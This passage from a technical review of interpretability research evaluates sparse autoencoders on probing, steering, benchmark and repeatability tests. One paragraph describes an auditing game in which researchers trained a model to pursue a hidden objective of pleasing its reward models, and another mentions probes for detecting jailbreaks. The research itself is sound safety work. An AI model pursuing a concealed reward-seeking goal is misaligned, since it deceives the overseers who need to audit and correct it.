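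Model size is another limit. VPD used about 13 billion tokens to decompose a model trained on about 52 billion. Because the importance predictor is so large, training it took roughly twice as much computation as training the language model, by a simple count of weights and tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues think better searches and better importance predictors would help with larger models.

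## Adequacy for a task

Testing a weight decomposition only on realistic removals makes the standard depend on what someone wants to do with the network. A more radical proposal is to judge a decomposition only by its usefulness, so that it is good enough if it does better than a specified baseline at a specified task. For example, latents used to catch harmful requests to a chatbot are good enough if they catch more of these requests than a simple classifier trained on the same examples, whether or not each latent has one meaning.

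Whether a decomposition is adequate for a task depends heavily on what the researcher already knows. To detect a known concept, or to steer a model towards it, a researcher can start from labelled examples. This isn't possible if they suspect that a model has a fault but don't know what it is. Most experiments so far concern known concepts.

### Detecting a known concept

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) uses 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a person wrote a text. The researchers trained probes (classifiers) to predict the answer from Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. The baselines were logistic regression, which learns a single direction, and four other standard methods. For the SAE probes, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two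 classes and fitted a logistic regression to those.

They scored each probe by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. They then asked what a researcher gains by having SAE probes available at all:

gain = test AUC of the best method with SAE probes available − test AUC of the best method without them

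"Best" here means best on separate validation data, since a real user can't see the test answers. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A researcher who has both will choose the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test data than with logistic regression alone.

With up to 1,024 training examples per task, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more when the data were poor, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to fit noise. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score in any setting.

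They also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, a single latent recognised English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC dropped to 0.64 on French sentences because it didn't activate on the French phrase. Discarding latents with irrelevant descriptions recovered only a small part of such losses, so the main problem was that the relevant latents were too narrow.

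In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a task directly useful for safety, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. On new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect and SAEs did worse. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research "for the moment".

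A linear probe outperforms SAEs in these comparisons without decomposing the activation. It finds a single direction relevant to one question and doesn't show what else the activation contains. An SAE that does worse than a probe may therefore still describe the activation well, but the result removes one practical reason for wanting that description.

The strength of the baseline can also decide the result, so beating a baseline means little unless researchers have put equal effort into it. An earlier study by Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes that use the highest value each latent reaches anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes beat the baseline 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent when the probes used only the last token. The share fell from 19.6 to 8.7 per cent when they added a baseline that learns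 which tokens to draw on.

### Steering towards a known concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering on the same 500 concepts, which they took from published descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of them containing the concept. To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 an ordinary instruction and pushed its activations towards the concept as it answered. A second language model then rated the answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction, and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

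score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the score zero. A method therefore can't do well by making the model repeat the word "bridge" forever. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
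| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation when a concept is absent from the average when it is present. ReFT-r1, a method by Wu and colleagues, trains one direction to both detect a concept and steer the model.

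The methods rank very differently on detection and steering. The linear probe is among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Using the training examples to choose a latent raises the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but doesn't improve its steering. The word-count classifier detects concepts almost as well as the best methods without using the network, because texts that a language model writes about a concept contain words characteristic of it. A high detection score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method has found anything inside the network.

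Some of the SAE's poor showing may come from the descriptions. Wu and colleagues say that these tend to name single words and miss more abstract concepts. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, suggest a further reason, which is that the texts that activate a latent don't show what the latent does to the output. They measure the effect directly:

1. Multiply the latent's direction by the model's output weights, which gives the 20 tokens it should promote most.
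2. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the latent's value sharply.
3. Take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest, and compute P = (1 − r/V) × p, where r is its rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is its probability.
4. Subtract the value of P without the intervention. The result is the latent's output score.

For a token near the top of the ranking, P is close to its probability. One example latent responds to the word "primary" and has an output score of 0.000005. Raising its value makes the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent promotes the word "hair", though other tokens activate it most. Its output score is 0.81, and raising its value moderately produces coherent sentences about hair. Few latents both responded to a word and promoted it. Latents that respond to a word were mostly in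 the first half of the network, and those that promote a word were mostly in the last third.

On the AxBench concepts, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of the larger model, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. LoRA scores 0.602 and 0.580 at these layers, and prompting scores about 1.07 at both. Arad and colleagues describe their improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their filtered results with AxBench's scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their own unfiltered scores were already well above those, so filtering alone improved the score by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Discarding a latent also seems to discard the concept attached to it. If so, the filtered average covers fewer concepts than the baselines' averages, and presumably easier ones.

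Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with human labels, using the topic tags, such as "baseball", that Stack Exchange users give their posts. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted the tag, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these latents came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, though prompting still scored higher. They also used the output score, but leaving it out made only a modest difference, so the better labels probably matter more.

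That result isn't directly comparable with AxBench either. Tags are simpler than most AxBench concepts, and prompting also scored better on them. Keeping the 50 best matches favours topics that the SAE represents well, whereas AxBench tests each method on whatever concept comes up. Jørgensen and Hansen think SAE steering is more useful for checking what a latent means than for controlling a deployed model, since steering damages the model somewhat.

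Steering with a single latent may also be part of the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering, and that other latents whose directions resemble a probe's often steer about as well, as expected if a large dictionary has split the concept into several latents. The 2025 conclusion that SAEs steer poorly looks too strong, because it partly reflected how researchers chose and labelled latents. Even with these improvements, steering with SAEs does not work better than simply prompting the model.

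### Different tasks pick different dictionaries

If the task decides which decomposition is adequate, one dictionary may be the best for one task and a poor choice for another. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, measured how often this happens. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 1,000, and scored them on eight measures. Four of these are the loss recovered, automated explanation, absorption, and probing with a few latents. A fifth is the causal editing score. The other three involve removing or suppressing something:

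- **Unlearning** suppresses latents that are active on dangerous biology texts and checks whether the model forgets that subject but keeps its other knowledge.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has confused two properties, such as profession and gender, because they always occurred together in its training data. It removes the latents for gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions.
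- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the latents for one profession and checks that the classifier for that profession gets worse while those for other professions don't.

The best settings depended on the measure. For most designs:

| Measure | Effect of a larger dictionary | L0 that works best |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | High |
| Automated explanation | Better | Low |
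| Absorption | Worse | High |
| Spurious correlation removal | Worse | Moderate |

The Matryoshka SAE, which uses nested dictionaries, scored best on five of the eight measures at ordinary levels of sparsity, though it reconstructed activations less well than some other designs. The oldest design, which uses a plain L1 penalty, did worst on most measures, but when more than 200 latents were active it did best at probing with one latent. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They decline to combine the measures into one score, because any set of weights would be arbitrary.

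Chanin's 2026 audit weakens some of these rankings. He advises against using SCR and TPP, two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs led. When he removed 500 latents at a time, both scores got worse as an SAE was trained, which would mean that training makes it less useful. He also tested SCR on synthetic data with known features. When he removed ten latents, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 removed, SCR had a correlation of −0.64 with how closely the latents matched the true features, so better dictionaries tended to score lower.

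The benchmark also often fails to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably separated the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including SCR with ten latents, a different variant scored best for each random start. The best task-based measure was a version of probing that uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, probably because it averages over so many tasks. Even this score can reach a ceiling. In the synthetic test, probes with 16 latents detected single features with over 99 per cent accuracy for nearly every trained SAE, even though the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

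Some changes in how SAEs rank from one task to another are real, and others are noise. Dictionary size has large effects on reconstruction and absorption, and these make sense given feature splitting. A small difference between two similar SAEs on one measure is usually little reason to choose one over the other.

### Finding circuits and causal variables

A task can also be closer to what interpretability researchers want to know. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks and five models that tests whether a method can locate a mechanism. In one part, the method must find the components and connections a model needs for the task, and its score depends on how well the model still works with only those, over a range of circuit sizes. In the other part, the method must find where the model stores a variable from a proposed algorithm, and the benchmark checks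 the answer with interventions.

Distributed alignment search did best at finding causal variables, and SAE latents did no better than the model's own neurons. The comparison favors distributed alignment search, which learns its subspace from examples of the variable it has to find, while an SAE has to contain the variable already. Even so, SAE latents should have beaten neurons if they were the units in which a network computes.

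A public competition on the same benchmark followed later in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods helped to find circuits, and that using nonlinear functions substantially improved results on causal variables. The second result calls for caution because the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues tested scored perfectly even on untrained networks. A competition that rewards accuracy gives entrants a reason to use such maps, unless it also applies controls such as tests on untrained networks.

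### Discovering an unknown concept

Peng and colleagues argue in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) that the negative results come from testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. Detection and steering require the user to supply a concept, whereas the goal of discovery is to find one. For example, a hospital might want to know which properties of medical notes predict a patient's outcome, or an auditor might look for unsuspected properties of job applications that bias a model's decisions. Nobody can train a linear probe for an unnamed concept, so the baseline that beat SAEs at detection isn't available in the same form for discovery.

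SAEs can still be compared with other methods, as Kantamneni and colleagues did in two cases. In one, the task was to distinguish texts written by people from texts written by ChatGPT. A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.82, but it seemed to respond mainly to full stops and other punctuation. This led the researchers to a flaw in the data: the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. They could have found this flaw without an SAE, because their ordinary logistic regression was also most active on punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

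The other case is CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels were in fact ungrammatical. Three large language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression also identified wrongly labelled sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on them, probably because the SAE had learned the latent's direction without seeing the faulty labels.

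The SAE wasn't necessary in either case, but it may still have saved work. A probe mixes everything that distinguishes two groups into one direction, whereas an SAE lists several possible differences separately, often with already published descriptions. Measuring this advantage would require counting how many true differences a researcher finds in a fixed time with an SAE and with other tools.

An auditing game comes closer to such a measurement. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed the reward models used in its training would rate highly. Four teams who didn't know this had to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using SAEs, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and searching the training data. The fourth failed. It could query the model but had no access to its weights or training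 data.

This shows that SAEs can be part of a successful discovery, but not that the discovery depended on them, because the winning teams also had the training data. In a follow-up, the researchers found that semantic search, which retrieves training texts by their meaning, was a good baseline for this task. For someone who has the training data, searching it may well take fewer resources than training an SAE. Many outside auditors don't have the data, so SAEs could be the better option for them. The game also used only one model with one planted objective, so it can't show how often any of these tools would find a fault that arose by accident.

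Researchers can also use one tool for discovery and then another for control. Wu and colleagues released a dictionary of directions for 16,000 concepts, each trained on examples of one concept. It is better than an SAE at detecting and steering, but it covers only a preset list of concepts, which they took from descriptions of SAE latents. They regard the two approaches as complementary. A researcher could use an SAE to find an unexpected property that a model seems to represent, then collect examples and train a probe to detect it.

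### What success at a task leaves open

Adequacy for a task is easy to state precisely, and a better baseline is enough to refute it. Its weakness is that a method can succeed without describing the network. For detection, the trivial solution is a classifier trained on the labels, and a classifier that uses word counts doesn't use the network at all. Partly random dictionaries also come close to trained ones on several standard tasks. A supervised steering method can learn a direction that produces the right words through a pathway the model seldom uses.

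Researchers can rule out some of these solutions by settling on a dictionary before they choose the tasks. A probe for baseball would be useless if the next task concerned chess, while a good general dictionary should serve for both. Choosing the tasks afterwards also makes it harder to optimise a method for a particular benchmark. However, a general dictionary will usually do worse than a specialised tool on any task that someone can name in advance. It would make sense to compare general dictionaries with one another on the new tasks, and to use specialised tools to show how much better one could do.

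Success also applies only to the kind of data on which it was measured. The "living room" latent was adequate for English sentences but not for French ones, and its English score didn't reveal this. Similarly, a steering method tested on harmless instructions may fail on harmful ones, and a detector tested on last year's jailbreaks may miss new ones. Most of the detection and steering results above also come from open models with no more than 9 billion parameters. Extrapolating them to much larger models is risky, since Karvonen and colleagues found that nested dictionaries had a clear advantage on SCR in a 2-billion-parameter model but not in one with 160 million.

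A pragmatist can accept most of this and follow the advice of Leask and colleagues to choose a dictionary size that suits the task. A small dictionary may be enough to filter texts about dogs, while sorting advertisements by breed requires a larger one. Choosing between them requires some labelled examples, and testing the choice fairly requires a separate set of examples, as in Kantamneni and colleagues' procedure. On this view, two analysts can use different units for the same network without contradiction, as long as each set of units is adequate for its task.

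In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended this approach from SAEs to interpretability in general, arguing that researchers should judge their work by its effect on measurable tasks. The history of SAEs supports their argument, because without such tasks researchers could have kept counting better reconstruction as progress. They spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones were slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

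The tasks with the clearest scores are those for which someone already knows the answers, and these are also the tasks where understanding the network is least necessary. A labelled benchmark is only a proxy for finding faults that nobody has anticipated. Auditing games partly avoid this problem because the organisers know the answer and the players don't. However, these games take substantial resources to run, and a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one.

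## Whether a goal yields the same units twice

If a decomposition's units are supposed to belong to the network itself, and not only to be useful for a task, anyone who repeats the procedure should find the same ones. Repeatability can mean several things:

- **A unique optimum:** only one decomposition scores best by the stated criterion, apart from irrelevant differences such as the order of the latents.
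- **Agreement between runs:** training the same method again from a different random start gives the same units.
- **Agreement between methods:** different methods with the same goal give the same units.

None of these guarantees the others. A loss may have a single best solution that training rarely reaches. Runs may agree because they share a bias, as when the sparsity rule always favors using one latent for two features that often occur together. Two methods may each be repeatable and still disagree with each other. Repeatability is also trivial to achieve, since listing a network's neurons gives the same units every time.

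### Two random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had about 32,000 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values.

Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They paired the latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

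By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight, and this share seemed to level off above zero.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had an explanation score of 0.87, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single run therefore seems to miss some interpretable latents, although latents that recurred in more runs had better explanation scores on average.

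Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at a time, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2, including one by Braun and colleagues, had found over 90 per cent of latents shared, perhaps because they used smaller SAEs with ReLU. Braun and colleagues also report that their training was robust to two seeds that changed both the training texts and the starting values, but that may refer to how well the SAEs performed rather than whether they learned the same latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

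Training SAEs from the same seed can also make their latents agree. Another study had matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection used in that study had started from one seed. This probably contributed to the matches.

### How far training choices matter

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers shouldn't accept such low agreement as inevitable. They propose reporting the average similarity between two dictionaries under the best one-to-one pairing:

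agreement = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)|, summed over the n pairs

Here aᵢ is a decoder direction from one run and a′ⱼ is its partner from the other. A score of 1 means the two dictionaries contain the same directions, ignoring order, length and sign.

TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, scored about 0.80. This is compatible with the 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found, because 0.80 is an average similarity, while their figure is the share of latents above a cutoff. The 0.80 was also calculated without the encoder, and it comes from a smaller dictionary on a different part of the network. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each SAE design, so 0.80 is what careful tuning can achieve.

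The two studies conflict on which design is most repeatable. Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK agreed more across runs than the L1 design, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite on GPT-2. The models and tuning differed, so neither result shows that one design is more repeatable in general.

Song and colleagues also ran tests on synthetic data with known features. With 16 features in eight dimensions, three present at a time, TopK recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the L1 design. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions would score about 0.6 in so few dimensions, so the L1 design did barely better than chance.

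That test gave TopK the right number of latents. In a larger test with 80 features, 160 latents recovered the features well (0.95), but two runs agreed less (0.77) because several latents could represent the same feature. With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. Better training can't fully solve this problem in a real network, where nobody knows how many features there are.

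Rare latents were also less stable in Pythia, with an average similarity across runs of 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most common. Song and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's limited size, since SAEs trained on their synthetic data gave common features a disproportionate share of the latents. Design, sparsity and training time account for part of the instability, but the rest may come from using a dictionary of fixed size when the number of features is unknown.

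### When a sparse code is unique

Mathematicians have studied a related question, which is when an activation can be written in only one way as a combination of at most K directions from a dictionary. The classical answer has the same form as Bhalla and colleagues' condition for capturing a manifold, with K in place of the number of dimensions. If μ is again the largest similarity between any two directions, known as the dictionary's coherence, the combination is unique when

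μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

To see why, suppose two different combinations of K directions give the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves a weighted sum of at most 2K directions that equals zero. The other directions, at most 2K − 1 of them, have to cancel the one with the largest coefficient, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it. If (2K − 1)μ is less than 1, they can't cancel all of it, so two different combinations can't give the same activation.

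With 10 active latents, the limit on coherence is 1/19, or about 0.053. With 64, it is 1/127, or about 0.008. A dictionary of 16,384 directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions can't meet the 0.008 limit, because its coherence must be at least about 0.035 (the Welch bound). The condition can therefore hold for at most 14 active latents in a dictionary of that size. It is sufficient but not necessary, so codes with more active latents might still be unique.

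Even if that condition holds, it only makes the code unique for a given dictionary. Two training runs produce two dictionaries, so repeatability also requires the dictionary to be unique. Song and colleagues use a theorem that guarantees a unique dictionary, up to the order and scale of its directions. It applies if both dictionaries perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of activations with K latents per activation, and no two combinations of K latents give the same result.

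The theorem requires K × C(D, K)² suitable examples, where D is the number of latents and K is the number active on each example. That is about 940,000 for the test with 16 features. TopK nearly succeeded with 50,000, so the requirement is stricter than necessary, at least in that case. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the number has more than 300 digits. Real SAEs also leave reconstruction errors, and their training may not reach the best solution. The theorem shows that sparse dictionaries can be unique, but it doesn't guarantee that an SAE trained on a language model will be.

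### Distinguishable units are not repeatable units

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* turns the coherence condition into a score. The paper defines a network's basic units, or atoms, as directions that reconstruct activations sparsely and remain distinguishable from one another. It measures fidelity by explained variance, and distinguishability by what it calls stability:

stability = the largest q for which μ_q < 1 / (2K_q − 1)

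K_q is the q-quantile of the number of active units per input, and μ_q is the q-quantile of the overlap between pairs of units. A stability of 0.9 means that the condition holds if we ignore the tenth of inputs with the most active units and the tenth of pairs with the most overlap.

Neurons had high fidelity but low stability. Published SAEs for Gemma and Llama models were generally more stable than neurons but reconstructed the activations less well. The paper's own variant, BiJumpReLU, lets a latent be positive or negative and sets it to zero unless it passes a learned threshold in either direction. These are averages over six layers of Gemma 2 2B, on Wikipedia text:

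| SAE | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Published SAE, 16,000 latents | 72.2% | 67.9% |
| ReLU | 75.5% | 85.6% |
| TopK, 50 active | 88.7% | 39.3% |
| TopK, 20 active | 79.6% | 84.9% |
| JumpReLU | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3% | 99.8% |

BiJumpReLU had the highest average on both measures in all eight combinations of model and data set. But the newly trained SAEs for this model had about 221,000 latents and only 300,000 training activations per layer, so they were large enough to work almost like lookup tables. Also, in a dictionary of this size, each latent could overlap heavily with nearly 500 others on average even with a stability score of 99.8 per cent.

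Stability describes a single dictionary, and none of these figures compares two training runs. Two dictionaries can both have perfect stability without sharing a unit. The paper measures overlap after rescaling the activation space according to the dictionary itself, because a network could stretch its activations and undo the stretch in the next layer without changing its output. Under this measure, any set of independent directions counts as perfectly perpendicular if it has as many directions as the space has dimensions. An arbitrary rotation of the axes therefore gets a perfect score for both fidelity and stability.

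TopK with 50 active latents, for example, has the lowest stability in the table, but Song and colleagues found TopK among the most repeatable designs across seeds. They used a different model and a smaller dictionary.

Across 40 combinations of data set, model and SAE design, stability had a rank correlation of 0.71 with monosemanticity. To measure monosemanticity, the researchers sampled ten units at each place they studied, took up to ten inputs that activated each unit, and found the largest share that fitted one concept. This tests whether a unit's inputs are coherent, which is only one meaning of "monosemantic". The 40 combinations also cover only five SAE designs, so general differences between the designs could account for much of the correlation.

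### Many explanations of one small network

The problem extends beyond SAEs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit. A circuit here is a part of the network that still gives the right answers when the rest is removed.

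They found 85 perfect circuits. For each circuit, they listed every interpretation of its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations. This gave about 536 interpretations per circuit, or over 45,000 in total. They also proposed two algorithms for XOR and tested them with interchange interventions. Both matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. Unrestricted alignment maps make such matches easy to produce, but the 85 circuits don't involve one.

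As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

These counts probably overstate the disagreement. XOR has only four inputs, so a circuit has few chances to fail. Two circuits also count as different even if they differ by one unimportant connection. But preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one answer. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who want uniqueness could also require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They add that uniqueness may not be necessary. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics use different quantities but make the same predictions.

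### Different units or different coordinates

Runs could disagree because the goal is underspecified and allows dictionaries that describe a network differently, or because they describe the same thing in different coordinates. Suppose one SAE covers a circle with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. No latent in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any latent in the other, so the two share no latents under the 0.7 rule. Yet both sets span the same plane and can reconstruct every point on the circle. We would expect this kind of disagreement if the tiling account of SAEs is right.

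Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for this pattern in 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. They matched latents by decoder direction alone, a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose's, and found that a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs on average. Most latents either reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

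The unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5 per cent of runs, were active less often than the stable ones and responded more often to surface details such as word fragments. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. They also built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most across runs. After brief further training, the new SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

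The unstable latents differed from run to run but lay in similar regions of the activation space. A classifier trained to recognise them by their directions in one SAE worked about as well on another. The subspace they spanned in one run also captured the unstable directions of other runs well. In a synthetic test with features confined to a few dimensions, SAEs likewise recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

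This supports the idea of different coordinates, but the shared region is very large. The unstable latents effectively occupy about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions contains, on average, 60 per cent of any direction's squared length, so the overlap has to be well above that to count as evidence. A region this large could also hold many separate features, and a given run may have missed some of them.

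A stricter test would compare small groups of latents:

1. Use one set of texts to match small groups of latents between two runs.
2. On new texts, add up what each group contributes to the reconstruction, and check whether the two sums are nearly the same vector.
3. Remove each group's contribution from the network's activation and check whether the outputs change in the same way.
4. Repeat this with random groups of the same size, and on synthetic data with known features.

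If the runs differ only in their coordinates, the matched groups should pass and the random groups should fail. If one run captures something the other misses, no small group will match it. The latent for Supreme Court citations would be a good test case. Either a few latents in the other SAE jointly reproduce its contribution, or that SAE doesn't represent those citations separately. The groups must be small because two whole dictionaries that reconstruct activations well would pass automatically.

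Passing this test would support a goal whose unit is the subspace, but not one whose unit is the single latent. An SAE with six latents for colours and shapes and another with nine for their combinations could pass because their latents match as groups, even though only the first has a latent for "red". Subspaces aren't always repeatable either, since block methods sometimes split the same shape differently from one seed to the next.
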